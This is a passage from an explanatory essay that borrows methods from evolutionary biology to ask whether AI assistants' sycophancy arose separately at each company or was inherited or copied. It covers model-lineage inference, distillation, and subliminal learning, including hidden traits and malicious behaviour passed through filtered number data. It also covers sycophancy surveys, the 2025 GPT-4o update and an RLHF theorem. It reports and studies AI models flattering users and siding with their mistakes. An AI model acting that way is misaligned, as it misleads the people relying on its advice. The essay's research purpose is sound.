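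In practice r differs from pair to pair, and two models from the same company usually have more in common than two from different companies. It is also hard to estimate r from a survey that measures each model's flattery once, although mistakes that models share on the same questions offer some indirect evidence.

Biologists can check whether a trait follows the family tree before they correct for it. Macklin-Cordes and Round explain that the test shuffles the trait's values among the species many times and checks whether the real contrasts between related species are smaller than in at least 95 per cent of the shuffles. If so, relatives resemble one another more than they would by chance. But these methods need many species, and the best-known AI assistants belong to only a handful of families. One popular statistic is unreliable with fewer than 20 species, and another, for traits that are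 simply present or absent, needs more than 50.

### When a pattern has a single origin

Even a perfect family tree can't show whether two traits are connected if each arose only once. All mammals make milk, and all have three small bones in each middle ear, which no other animals have. Because each trait arose once, the thousands of species with both count as a single coincidence, which is no evidence that milk has anything to do with hearing.

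Maddison and FitzJohn showed in *The Unsolved Challenge to Phylogenetic Correlation Tests for Categorical Characters* (2015) that standard tests can report a significant association when one event deep in the past could explain the pattern. In Boyko and Beaulieu's summary of the result, the most widely used test, Mark Pagel's from 1994, almost always finds strong evidence of correlation in such cases.

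Pagel's test compares two accounts of how the traits evolved. In the first, each trait appears and disappears at its own rate, while in the second, the rates for one trait depend on whether the other is present. Mammals kept both traits along many branches, and the second account can fit this well by treating the combination as unusually stable. Those branches then count as evidence that the traits are connected, even though neither trait changed on them.

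Boyko and Beaulieu propose a partial remedy that allows for a hidden factor making traits change faster in some parts of the tree than in others. This gives the hypothesis of no connection a fairer chance of fitting the data. It should reduce false alarms, but no statistical method can make up for a trait having arisen only once.

AI assistants are a difficult case of the same problem, because nearly all of them are made through pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training. If every assistant in a survey has had preference training, the contrast in preference training between any two of them is zero, so differences in flattery can't be compared with differences in preference training.

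Comparing each assistant with its own base model, which has had no preference training, would not by itself show that preference training causes the flattery. The assistant has also been trained on example conversations, uses a chat format, and has probably had safety training. Any of these differences could be responsible, and repeating the comparison at ten companies would not separate their effects if all ten made the same changes together. An experiment would have to vary one stage of training while leaving the others alone.

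### Trees built from what models write

Developers who share a model on the website Hugging Face can name the model they started from, but they don't have to, and no mechanism exists to check what they write. The makers of closed models often publish nothing about their models' ancestry. Researchers have therefore tried to infer ancestry from how models behave.

An early attempt borrowed a measure of distance from population genetics, where researchers compare how often each variant of a gene occurs in two populations. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, treated each model as a population, an unfinished line of text as a gene, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the variant. They cut off lines of mathematics or computer code at random points and sampled each model's continuation of 128 such lines, 32 times each. If P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies with which two models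 choose a given token after a given line, their similarity is

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

and the distance between them is −log S. The sums run over all lines and all tokens. With a single line, a model that splits evenly between two tokens and a model that always picks the first of them have a similarity of about 0.71 and a distance of about 0.35. A standard algorithm then builds a tree from the distances.

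Yax and colleagues tested the method on five Mistral-family models whose developers had disclosed how they made them. It reconstructed the family tree exactly from mathematics prompts, but with code prompts it got the branches right and misplaced the root. In a larger set of 111 open and 45 closed models, it grouped most models with their own families.

The tree misrepresents some relationships. A biological ancestor is usually extinct, but Mistral 7B is still available, and the algorithm puts it at the tip of a branch as if it were a cousin of its own descendants. Chat interfaces add hidden text around the prompt, so two chat models may not be continuing the same text. The tree also mixed together OPT, Pythia and part of Falcon, three model families from different organisations whose developers had each used a version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two models can therefore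 look related because they were trained on the same text, even if neither descends from the other.

In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared models by their whole answers. They gave 600 benchmark questions to 305 models, used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compressed each model's lists into a single list of 128 numbers. Models that answer alike have similar final lists.

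The test used 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face records as related and 83 random pairs assumed to be unrelated. A classifier was trained on four-fifths of the pairs and tested on the rest. The best version scored a related pair higher than an unrelated one 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 78.8 per cent for PhyloLM. Prompts made of random words worked about as well as real questions.

This is an impressive score on a fairly easy test. Two models picked at random from 305 will usually differ in age, size and maker, and each run held out about 33 pairs for testing. It is harder to distinguish a model's descendant from an unrelated model trained on the same data, and the test had no category for such unrelated models. Wu and colleagues found that many of the classifier's false positives were related models whose relationship was missing from the records, such as different versions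 of Alibaba's Qwen. But the false positives also included a Falcon model paired with a Qwen model. The two may have been trained on similar data, or the classifier may have been wrong.

In another experiment relevant to branch lengths, they fine-tuned a Llama model on mathematics problems and measured how far it moved from the original. Training on ten problems moved it by 0.69, and training on 10,000 moved it by 0.80. Under Brownian motion, a thousand times as much training should move a model about 32 times as far. Part of the 0.69 may be noise, since answers vary from one run to the next, but the amount of training data is evidently a poor predictor of how much a model's behaviour will change.

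### A map of models over time

In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) studied how similarity between models varies with release date. They asked 32 models from six families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral) 10,000 questions from 13 benchmarks. For each pair of models, they measured the average distance in meaning between their answers to the same question.

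For 21 of the 32 models, the most similar other model belonged to the same family. Given the sizes of the families, we would expect about five by chance, so family membership clearly matters. But its influence seems to be weaker among recent models. The average distance from a model to those in other families fell with release date, and when Qiao and colleagues grouped the models by similarity, several groups of newer models contained products of more than one company. The distance still fell with release date when they used three other programs to encode the answers.

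This trend is uncertain evidence about ancestry. Company name was the only evidence of descent, and a company may train a new base model from scratch under the old brand. The two clearest outliers, GPT-2 from 2019 and a Qwen model from 2024, are also among the older models and may account for part of the decline. Most benchmark questions also have correct answers, so improvement alone will make models' answers more similar.

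Qiao and colleagues also prove that two models must behave alike if each has learned its training target well, the targets are similar, and training covered the kinds of prompts that users send. This holds whatever their architecture or starting point. Models can therefore converge in behaviour without sharing an ancestor or copying each other.

They also tested whether the distances fit a tree. Any four models can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, they added the distance within one pair to the distance within the other. On a perfect tree, the two largest of the three totals are equal. Here they differed on average by only about 1.5 per cent of the largest distance between any two models, but by 12 to 16 per cent in the worst cases. A tree therefore summarises most of the map well, but some parts of it poorly.

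Using a tree built from behaviour to correct a comparison of behaviour is risky. If assistants from two companies independently became flattering, their answers would become more alike and the tree would place them closer together. The correction would then treat their similarity as inherited and remove the convergence the researcher wanted to find. Biologists avoided this problem with the anoles by building the tree from DNA and then using it to study the legs. The equivalent for models would be a tree built from their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or from records of how developers made them.

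### Reconstructing who came from whom

When one model was made by fine-tuning another, researchers can also work out which is the parent. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, using the fact that fine-tuning makes the training examples more probable under the model. The fine-tuned child keeps much of what its parent learned and also learns something new.

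Their method measures how much more probable each task's examples are under one model than under another. For a parent and its child, this change should be large for the one task on which the developer trained the child and close to zero for the others. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest changes and δₘᵢₙ is the lowest, the score for a possible parent is

s = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δₘᵢₙ|)

Suppose the changes from a possible parent are 0.9 for mathematics, 0.05 for translation and −0.02 for summaries, which gives a score of 0.85. A grandparent would lack two rounds of training and might have changes of 0.9, 0.7 and 0, for a score of only 0.2. A descendant would have a negative change and a score below zero. The program then finds the tree with the highest total score.

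Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small trees themselves, with seven or nine models each, so they knew each model's true parent. The program identified the correct parent for 74 per cent of the models when it could use the actual training examples, and for 56 per cent when it had only new examples of the same tasks. Random guessing would be right at most 17 per cent of the time, and assuming that every model came straight from the base model would be right 32 per cent. On one set of trees, built from a larger Llama model, the program did worse than that assumption when it had only new examples.

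The researcher must also know all the fine-tuning tasks, have every model in the tree and be able to see the probability that each model gives to a chosen text. The main results assume that the researcher knows which model is the root. Few of these conditions hold for commercial assistants. Ogawa and colleagues also compared the models' weights directly, and the distances between them recovered every parent–child link, though not its direction. This suggests that tracing the ancestry of open models is manageable, while tracing that of closed models will depend mostly on what companies disclose.

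The method also excludes merged models because a tree allows each model only one parent. Developers make merged models by combining the weights of two or more parent models.

### Copying between branches

Merging is fairly easy to recognise from the weights, but a model can also take on another model's habits without receiving any of its weights. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. They may train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, or fine-tune it on the teacher's answers. The second method doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so a company can apply it to a competitor's product.

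A student model can get its weights from one source and its later training from another. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fine-tuned several Qwen models on answers from its own reasoning model. On Wu and colleagues' map, these models sit near the Qwen cluster. That position is correct for their weights, but a researcher who read the map as a family tree would miss DeepSeek's influence. If a trait came from DeepSeek's answers, correcting for Qwen ancestry would not account for it.

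Copying also happens by accident. In December 2023, users noticed that xAI's assistant, Grok, had refused a request by citing OpenAI's policies. Igor Babuschkin of xAI explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that the company had picked some up in its training data. The supply of such text has grown since then. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by late 2024 language models had helped write up to 24 per cent of the text in corporate press releases and about 18 per cent in consumer complaints about financial services.

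A company can train its base model from scratch and still not have an independent lineage for a habit such as flattery, because the model may have been trained on millions of flattering answers from other companies' assistants. Release dates help a little in judging independence, since a model cannot have learned from text that did not exist when its developers collected the training data. An assistant whose base model learned only from text written before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 is better evidence of a separate origin than one from 2026, if its developers did not fine-tune it on another assistant's answers.

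Macklin-Cordes and Round distinguish direct transfer between lineages, which is common among bacteria and neighbouring languages, from similarity that arises because two lineages live in similar surroundings. The method of independent contrasts does not correct for either of these.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student model can copy a teacher's trait even after a company filters signs of that trait out of the training data. For example, a student might still inherit its teacher's flattery even if the company removed every compliment from the teacher's answers before training on them.

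Researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every response that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. Before this training, the model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time; afterwards, it did so more than 60 per cent of the time. Numbers generated without the owl instruction had no comparable effect.

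The researchers repeated the experiment with a more worrying trait. They fine-tuned a larger model, GPT-4.1, to write insecure code, which also makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then had it produce lists of numbers and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of a set of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of ordinary teachers.

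The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. For example, a Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pick up that model's preferences. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, but according to OpenAI they started training from the same initial weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain this. If a teacher and a student start with the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, training the student to imitate the teacher on any data will not move it away from the teacher, and will generally move it closer.

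The same effect appeared in an experiment with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The student saw only images of random noise and imitated only the teacher outputs that had nothing to do with digits. It still learned to classify more than half of a standard set of digits correctly, but only if it had started from the same initial weights as the teacher.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect largely to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have made different choices. Leaving these tokens out of the training mostly removed the effect, and rewording the prompts usually did too. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues selected parts of ordinary preference data to give models a hidden preference or a new persona. The selections worked on models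 with different architectures, so hidden influences of this kind do not always require a shared base model.

The number experiments matter most for counting origins within a family. If a company trains its new assistant on the cleaned outputs of its old one, and both come from the same base model, a shared bad habit should count as one origin even if nobody can find the habit in the data. Habits are much less likely to spread this way between companies with separate base models. But flattery hardly needs a hidden route, because any student model can imitate the compliments in the text.

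### A trait that distillation did not explain

Copying can happen in so many ways that one could attribute almost any similarity between models to it. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested one such explanation for a similarity in how models represent truth internally, and wrote down the prediction beforehand.

Vicidomini gave small models pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and recorded their internal activity at the end of each sentence. The differences between the true and false versions mostly lie along one direction in the space of possible activity. Vicidomini found a separate direction for each of 33 categories of fact, such as people's native languages and the makers of products, and measured the angles between them. These angles form a similar pattern in all 14 models, which come from six families. All 91 pairs of models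 agreed to some extent, with an average correlation of 0.80 after a correction for measurement error.

Vicidomini found no sign that the models shared the pattern because several had learned from larger teachers, concluding that distillation "leaves no measurable trace on this property". Meta distilled its two small Llama models, and Google trained the small Gemma model on a larger model's predictions. If this explained the pattern, models without a teacher should fit it less well. But TinyLlama and OLMo-2, which were trained from scratch without a teacher, ranked fifth and seventh of the 14 in average agreement with the others, above both Llama models and both Gemma models.

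This is decent evidence against one explanation, though the test has limits. Llama and Gemma had different teachers, so there was no strong reason to expect distillation to make them resemble each other. All the models have fewer than four billion parameters, small by current standards, and the main measurements come from one data set and one researcher.

In the same data, pairs from the same family agreed at 0.86 on average and pairs from different families at 0.79, a gap of almost four standard errors. Shared history therefore affects this trait, although most of the agreement is also present between families. The result also does not rule out shared text as the cause, since TinyLlama and OLMo-2 had no teacher but still learned from large collections of web pages.

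The owl experiments and this test are compatible. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model an unusual trait and looked for it in a student with the same base model, where any change was easy to see. Vicidomini looked at a pattern that all the models already had, including those without a teacher, so distillation could explain little of it. To find out whether flattery was copied or arose separately, researchers would likewise need to test models that never had a flattering teacher.

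## Sycophancy as a product of preference training

If companies did not copy flattery from one another's assistants, each may have selected for it separately, most likely during preference training. A 2026 theorem gives the exact condition under which such training makes a behaviour more common, and it has the same form as an equation biologists use for natural selection. How much the theorem can explain depends partly on how widespread and uniform sycophancy is.

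### How common sycophancy is

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, gave 11 models from seven companies 3,027 requests for advice and compared the models' answers with people's answers. The models validated the user's feelings or outlook in 72 per cent of their answers, against 22 per cent for people. They accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88 per cent, against 60 per cent for people.

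Another of the team's tests avoids the dispute among researchers over whether kind words should count as sycophancy. It used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers took 1,591 posts in which readers had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's point of view. On average, the models told both parties that they were in the right in 48 per cent of the pairs of stories. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15 per cent, GPT-5 in 22 per cent and Llama-3-8B in 68 per cent. Three of the 11 models did better than the 25 per cent that would result from tossing a coin for each story.

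In the broadest survey, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 messages to each of 54 models from eight companies. In each message, a user faces a decision, such as how to invest some money, and mentions which way they are leaning. On average across the messages, every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. There was no significant trend in this tendency among models released since 2024.

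In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often models reverse their verdicts to agree with a user. They asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad and kept, for each model, the choices on which it gave the same verdict at least 80 per cent of the time. They then asked again in a new conversation where the user stated a preference opposed to that verdict. Gemini 3 Flash switched to the user's view in 5.3 per cent of its answers and Mistral-7B in 55.7 per cent. The lowest rates may reflect little sycophancy, since a model could pass the first step and still contradict its usual verdict in one answer out of five. That inconsistency can't explain the highest rates. Rates also varied between closely related models, with two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 reversing their verdicts in 52 and 8 per cent of answers.

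*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the autumn of 2026 in conversations where a simulated user keeps pressing for a preferred answer. Over 390 scenarios, the failure rate ranged from 26.2 per cent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4 per cent. These rates do not represent everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where only one made a DeepSeek model fail, kept that one. Failures also depended heavily on instructions. When the researchers told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its rate fell to 7.4 per cent, but it then often ignored or misdescribed what users had told it about their feelings.

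Newer models are not reliably more or less sycophantic. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored the sycophancy of three generations of Gemini from 1 to 5, with 5 the most sycophantic. Without special instructions, the average rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then fell for Gemini 3.0. The evidence is fairly weak, because the judge was a Gemini 3.0 model and the five people who checked its scores were Keough, three relatives and someone else he knew.

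Sycophancy depends on the product as well as the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the chat apps and developer interfaces of four companies. Many surveys use only the developer interface, as Jiang and colleagues did for GPT and Gemini, so their rates may differ from what ordinary users encounter.

Nearly every model is biased toward agreeing with the user, but the bias is about ten times as large in some models as in others. We would expect this if every company rewarded agreement during training, but to different degrees. We would also expect it if all the models learned some agreeableness from web text and the companies then suppressed it to different degrees. Showing that selection caused the bias therefore requires evidence about the rewards.

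### What people reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that both people and preference models, which developers train to predict people's choices, sometimes choose an agreeable answer over a correct one. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be chosen even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

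Cheng and colleagues found a similar bias in public collections of preference data. In pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice, 38 per cent of the preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33 per cent of the rejected ones. The preferred answers also avoided direct guidance more often, in 58 per cent of cases against 54 per cent. In 10,000 pairs from another collection, 5 per cent of the preferred answers validated the user and 47 per cent avoided direct guidance, compared with 4 and 41 per cent of the rejected ones.

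The preferred answers were not more likely to accept the user's framing in either collection. Yet models accept it far more often than people do, so a preference for that habit in data like these cannot be the reason. The explanation that raters like each sycophantic habit and training then teaches it to models therefore does not cover every case.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

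The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from earlier the same week, attributed the mistake to too much weight on short-term feedback.

Selection also happened when OpenAI decided what to release. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the model.

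In biological terms, this was close to a selection experiment, in which the reward changed and the trait changed with it. But the update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI restored the whole earlier version, so the recovery does not show which change was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no rates of sycophancy from before and after the update.

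Cheng and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment in the opposite direction, on a much smaller model. They trained Llama-3-8B by DPO on pairs of answers, marking the less validating answer as preferred wherever people had not validated the user. On requests for advice, the original model had validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did, while the retrained model validated them 12 points less often. The model also became more direct, although the pairs had not targeted directness, much as flies bred for late egg-laying also came to survive starvation better. Framing was again the exception, and after training against it the model still exceeded people by about 30 points. Preference training can clearly change some sycophantic habits a lot, but perhaps not all of them.

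### When optimization increases a behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward will raise the rate of a behaviour. Take a single prompt, and let π₀(y) be the probability that the model gives the answer y before preference training. (Shapira and colleagues call this the base policy. In practice the model has usually had supervised fine-tuning by then, so "starting model" is a safer name here.) Each answer has a reward r(y). RLHF looks for new probabilities π(y) that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the old ones. It maximizes

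E[r] − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

where E[r] is the average reward under the new probabilities, KL is a standard measure of how far they have moved from the old ones, and β is the strength of optimization. The larger β is, the less it costs to move. The solution multiplies each old probability by a weight w(y) = exp(βr(y)), where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x:

π(y) = π₀(y) × w(y) / E₀[w]

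E₀ is an average over the starting model's answers, and dividing by E₀[w] makes the new probabilities add up to 1. DPO trains toward the same solution.

Now let g(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. The average of g is then the rate of agreement. Before training it is E₀[g], and after training it is E₀[gw] / E₀[w]. The difference is

E₀[gw] / E₀[w] − E₀[g] = (E₀[gw] − E₀[g] × E₀[w]) / E₀[w] = Cov₀(g, w) / E₀[w]

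because the expression in brackets is the definition of the covariance between g and w. The weights are always positive, so agreement increases exactly when this covariance is positive. In other words, agreeing answers must have a larger average weight than the others. The same result holds for any other behaviour that one could put in place of g.

### The same equation in biology

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published a general formula for how the average of a trait z changes from one generation to the next:

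change in average z = Cov(w, z) / E[w] + E[w × Δz] / E[w]

Here w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and Δz is the difference between the offspring's trait and the parent's. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second allows for imperfect inheritance.

Shapira and colleagues do not mention Price, but their result is the Price equation without its second term. Answers take the place of individuals, and exp(βr) replaces the number of offspring. The second term vanishes because idealized training changes each answer's probability but not its content. Real training is less tidy because an adjustment that makes one answer more probable also changes how the network responds to other prompts.

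The parallel is a good reason to treat selection in preference training as more than a metaphor. It also carries over an old difficulty, because Price's equation holds whatever causes the covariance. A developer therefore can't use the equation to determine whether raters rewarded agreement itself or only the politeness that came with it.

### A worked example

Suppose that the starting model agrees with a user's mistake in 30 per cent of its answers. Agreeing answers earn a reward of 0.5, all others earn 0, and β is 1. The weights are then exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 for agreement and exp(0) = 1 for correction, so the new rate of agreement is

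(0.30 × 1.65) / (0.30 × 1.65 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.41.

The covariance formula gives the same increase. When g is either 0 or 1, the covariance is the rate of agreement, times the rate of disagreement, times the difference between the average weights:

0.30 × 0.70 × (1.65 − 1) / 1.195 ≈ 0.11.

With the same rewards, other starting rates and a stronger optimization give these results:

| Agreement before training | After, with β = 1 | After, with β = 5 |
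|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3% | 5% | 27% |
| 30% | 41% | 84% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% |

The first row holds for any reward. If the starting model never shows a behaviour, the covariance is zero and optimization cannot amplify it, just as selection could not have spread the sticklebacks' low-plate variant if no fish had carried it. Language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so a true zero is rare. But training can only reward answers that the model produces, and it may never produce a very rare one. In the earlier example, the base model flatters users in 3 per cent of answers and the assistants do so in 60 per cent. An increase that large would require β times the reward gap to be about 3.9, nearly eight times its value in the middle column.

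The covariance is also close to zero when a model almost always answers a question correctly, whatever the user believes. Preference training should therefore add little sycophancy on such questions. Jiang and colleagues found fewer reversals in more capable models, which is loosely consistent with this prediction, although their questions had no right answers.

Agreement can become less common even when it earns a higher average reward, because the exponential gives so much weight to the very best answers. When optimization is weak, the averages alone determine the direction of change, but Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction changes as optimization gets stronger. As an illustration, suppose that every agreeing answer earns 1, while one correction in ten is brilliant and earns 5 and the rest earn nothing. Agreement then has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5.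 With β at 0.1, agreement rises from 30 to 31 per cent. With β at 1, it falls to about 7 per cent because the brilliant corrections become much more common.

### How raters' bias becomes a reward

To turn raters' choices into r, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with a probability P that depends only on the difference between their rewards. Turned around, it gives the difference from the choices:

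r(a) − r(b) = ln(P / (1 − P))

The right-hand side is the log odds that a wins. The reward advantage of 0.5 in the worked example means that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one in 62 per cent of comparisons, which is not an extreme bias.

Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices fit this model and the data are unlimited, the average reward gap between agreement and correction equals the average log odds over all pairs with one answer that agrees and one that corrects. If the choices fit the model imperfectly, the reward is sure to favour agreement only if the bias exceeds a margin that depends on the size of the error.

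In the public preference data, 38 per cent of preferred answers and 33 per cent of rejected answers validated the user. If the two answers in each pair had been independent, a rough estimate is that the validating answer won about 55 per cent of the pairs in which only one answer did so. That is a reward gap of about 0.22, which would raise a starting rate of validating answers of 30 per cent to 35 per cent with β at 1, and to 56 per cent with β at 5. Even a slight bias can have a large effect if a developer optimizes hard, and companies seldom publish how hard they optimize.

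Even when raters usually prefer agreement, the learned reward can favour correction, because a few decisive losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that nine-tenths of the agreeing answers beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, while the remaining tenth are so crude that they win only 1 per cent of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons, but the average log odds are −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

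Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder to the user, or may share the user's mistake and think the agreeing answer is correct. The second should be more common when people rate answers to their own prompts, so they conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models. They did not test this, though it would be fairly easy to check. The thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update did come from people rating answers to their own prompts.

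Either reason could apply at every company, even if no two companies shared raters. The same pressure could then have increased agreement at each company separately.

### Measuring the bias in reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from existing tests, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and wrote prompts in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They then scored all 128 with three public reward models, the largest with about seven billion parameters.

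The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a first answer. On most prompts, answers that corrected the user scored higher, so optimization should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on the size of the score gaps in each direction and on how often the starting model already agrees.

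They then tested the predicted direction with best-of-N, a simpler form of optimization in which a program samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the model agreed 30 per cent of the time and every agreeing answer outscored every correction, the best of four answers would agree 76 per cent of the time, because a correction would be chosen only if all four answers were corrections. In the experiment, agreement rose with N on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of Llama 3 trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the version it started from.

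The best-of-N result is not fully independent, because the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to pick the winning answers. A different model wrote the answers in the second step, so the test still shows that the bias carries over to new text. The first measurement also has a weakness, which Shapira and colleagues point out. They told the writing model either to support the user or to be accurate, and the two instructions may have produced different styles. Some of the apparent preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for an encouraging tone. A few prompts are also odd tests of sycophancy, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

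### How much sycophancy this accounts for

The theorem and the experiments show that gentle optimization is enough to make a model agree with mistakes more often, if the starting model sometimes agrees with them and the learned reward is higher on average for agreement. They can also be used to predict, before training, whether agreement will become more or less common on a particular prompt. They do not show that the commercial assistants in the surveys became sycophantic in this way. Companies use larger reward models, private data and several rewards at once, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o implies that one of its rewards pushed against sycophancy.

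Some evidence also suggests that people want less flattery than the selection explanation might suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants make decisions, many of them after a conversation with an assistant, and told some of the assistants to be more sycophantic than usual. Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points respectively on a five-point scale. They suggest that companies may already have settled near the level of sycophancy that users like best. In the terms of the anole studies, that level would be an optimum, and selection would make a cold model more flattering and a fawning model less so. This would help explain why the average has hardly moved since 2024. However, most preference training uses choices between two answers, and people may judge differently when making those choices than when rating a whole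 conversation.

The main obstacle is that different training histories can produce the same rate of agreement in a finished assistant. An assistant that agrees with 41 per cent of mistakes could have started preference training at 30 per cent, with a reward gap of 0.5 and β at 1, or at 10 per cent, with a gap of about 1.8 and the same β. It could also have started at 41 per cent because of its training on text and example conversations, with raters who had no preference for agreement.

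## The stages of training at which sycophancy appears

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. In late 2026, three research groups used checkpoints to find out when sycophancy appears, since testing only the finished assistant can't show how often the model agreed with users before preference training. All three found a good deal of sycophancy before that stage, which suggests that preference training is not its only source. They disagree about how much a base model has, partly because they measured different things.

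### Whether sycophancy is one trait

Birds and bats inherited their forelimbs from a common ancestor but evolved wings separately, so biologists have to define a trait before they can count its origins. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers that apply the word to anything from agreeing with a false claim to holding back criticism. Of these, 44 cover models that openly contradict a correct answer to side with a user's mistake. Twelve cover open praise of the user's abilities or work, and only one covers subtler praise, such as judging the user's work by a lower standard.

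Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The experts broadly agreed that favouring a user's opinions is sycophantic, even when a model does it by choosing which facts to mention. They agreed less about how a model treats the user as a person. Most counted flattery as sycophantic, but they were divided over softened feedback and a reassuring tone.

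The choice of definition can reverse a ranking. SycEval, which tests whether models abandon correct answers when a user argues back, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered, but ELEPHANT, which uses requests for advice and accounts of quarrels, ranked Gemini as the least. Ye and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers could adjust agreement and praise separately inside a model. Training may therefore have favoured only one of them, and the two habits may have arisen a different number of times.

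### The first tests of base models

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews early tests of base models, which gave conflicting results. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large base models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. Also in 2023, Wei and colleagues found that the larger base versions of Google's PaLM agreed with users, and that instruction tuning increased this agreement.

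PaLM and the models in the 2022 study existed before ChatGPT, so they cannot have learned sycophancy from ChatGPT answers on the web. They probably learned it from text that people wrote. The base models in recent studies are weaker evidence that sycophancy comes from human writing, because their developers collected training text after chatbot answers had begun to spread.

### Separating influence from firmness

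Yao and colleagues argue that part of the disagreement comes from measuring sycophancy by counting changed answers. A model switches to a user's suggestion only if the suggestion's influence outweighs the model's preference for its own answer. A low rate of switching can mean that the user's opinion has little influence on the model, or that the model strongly preferred its original answer.

To separate the two, they tested 13 checkpoints, mostly of models with seven or eight billion parameters, from what they count as five lineages. These are Meta's Llama 3.1, the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Mistral 7B. Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 start from the same base model, so the set has only four base models. The researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions, with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability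 it gave each letter.

The gap is the model's lead for its own answer over the suggested one, in log odds:

gap = ln(p(own answer) / p(suggested answer))

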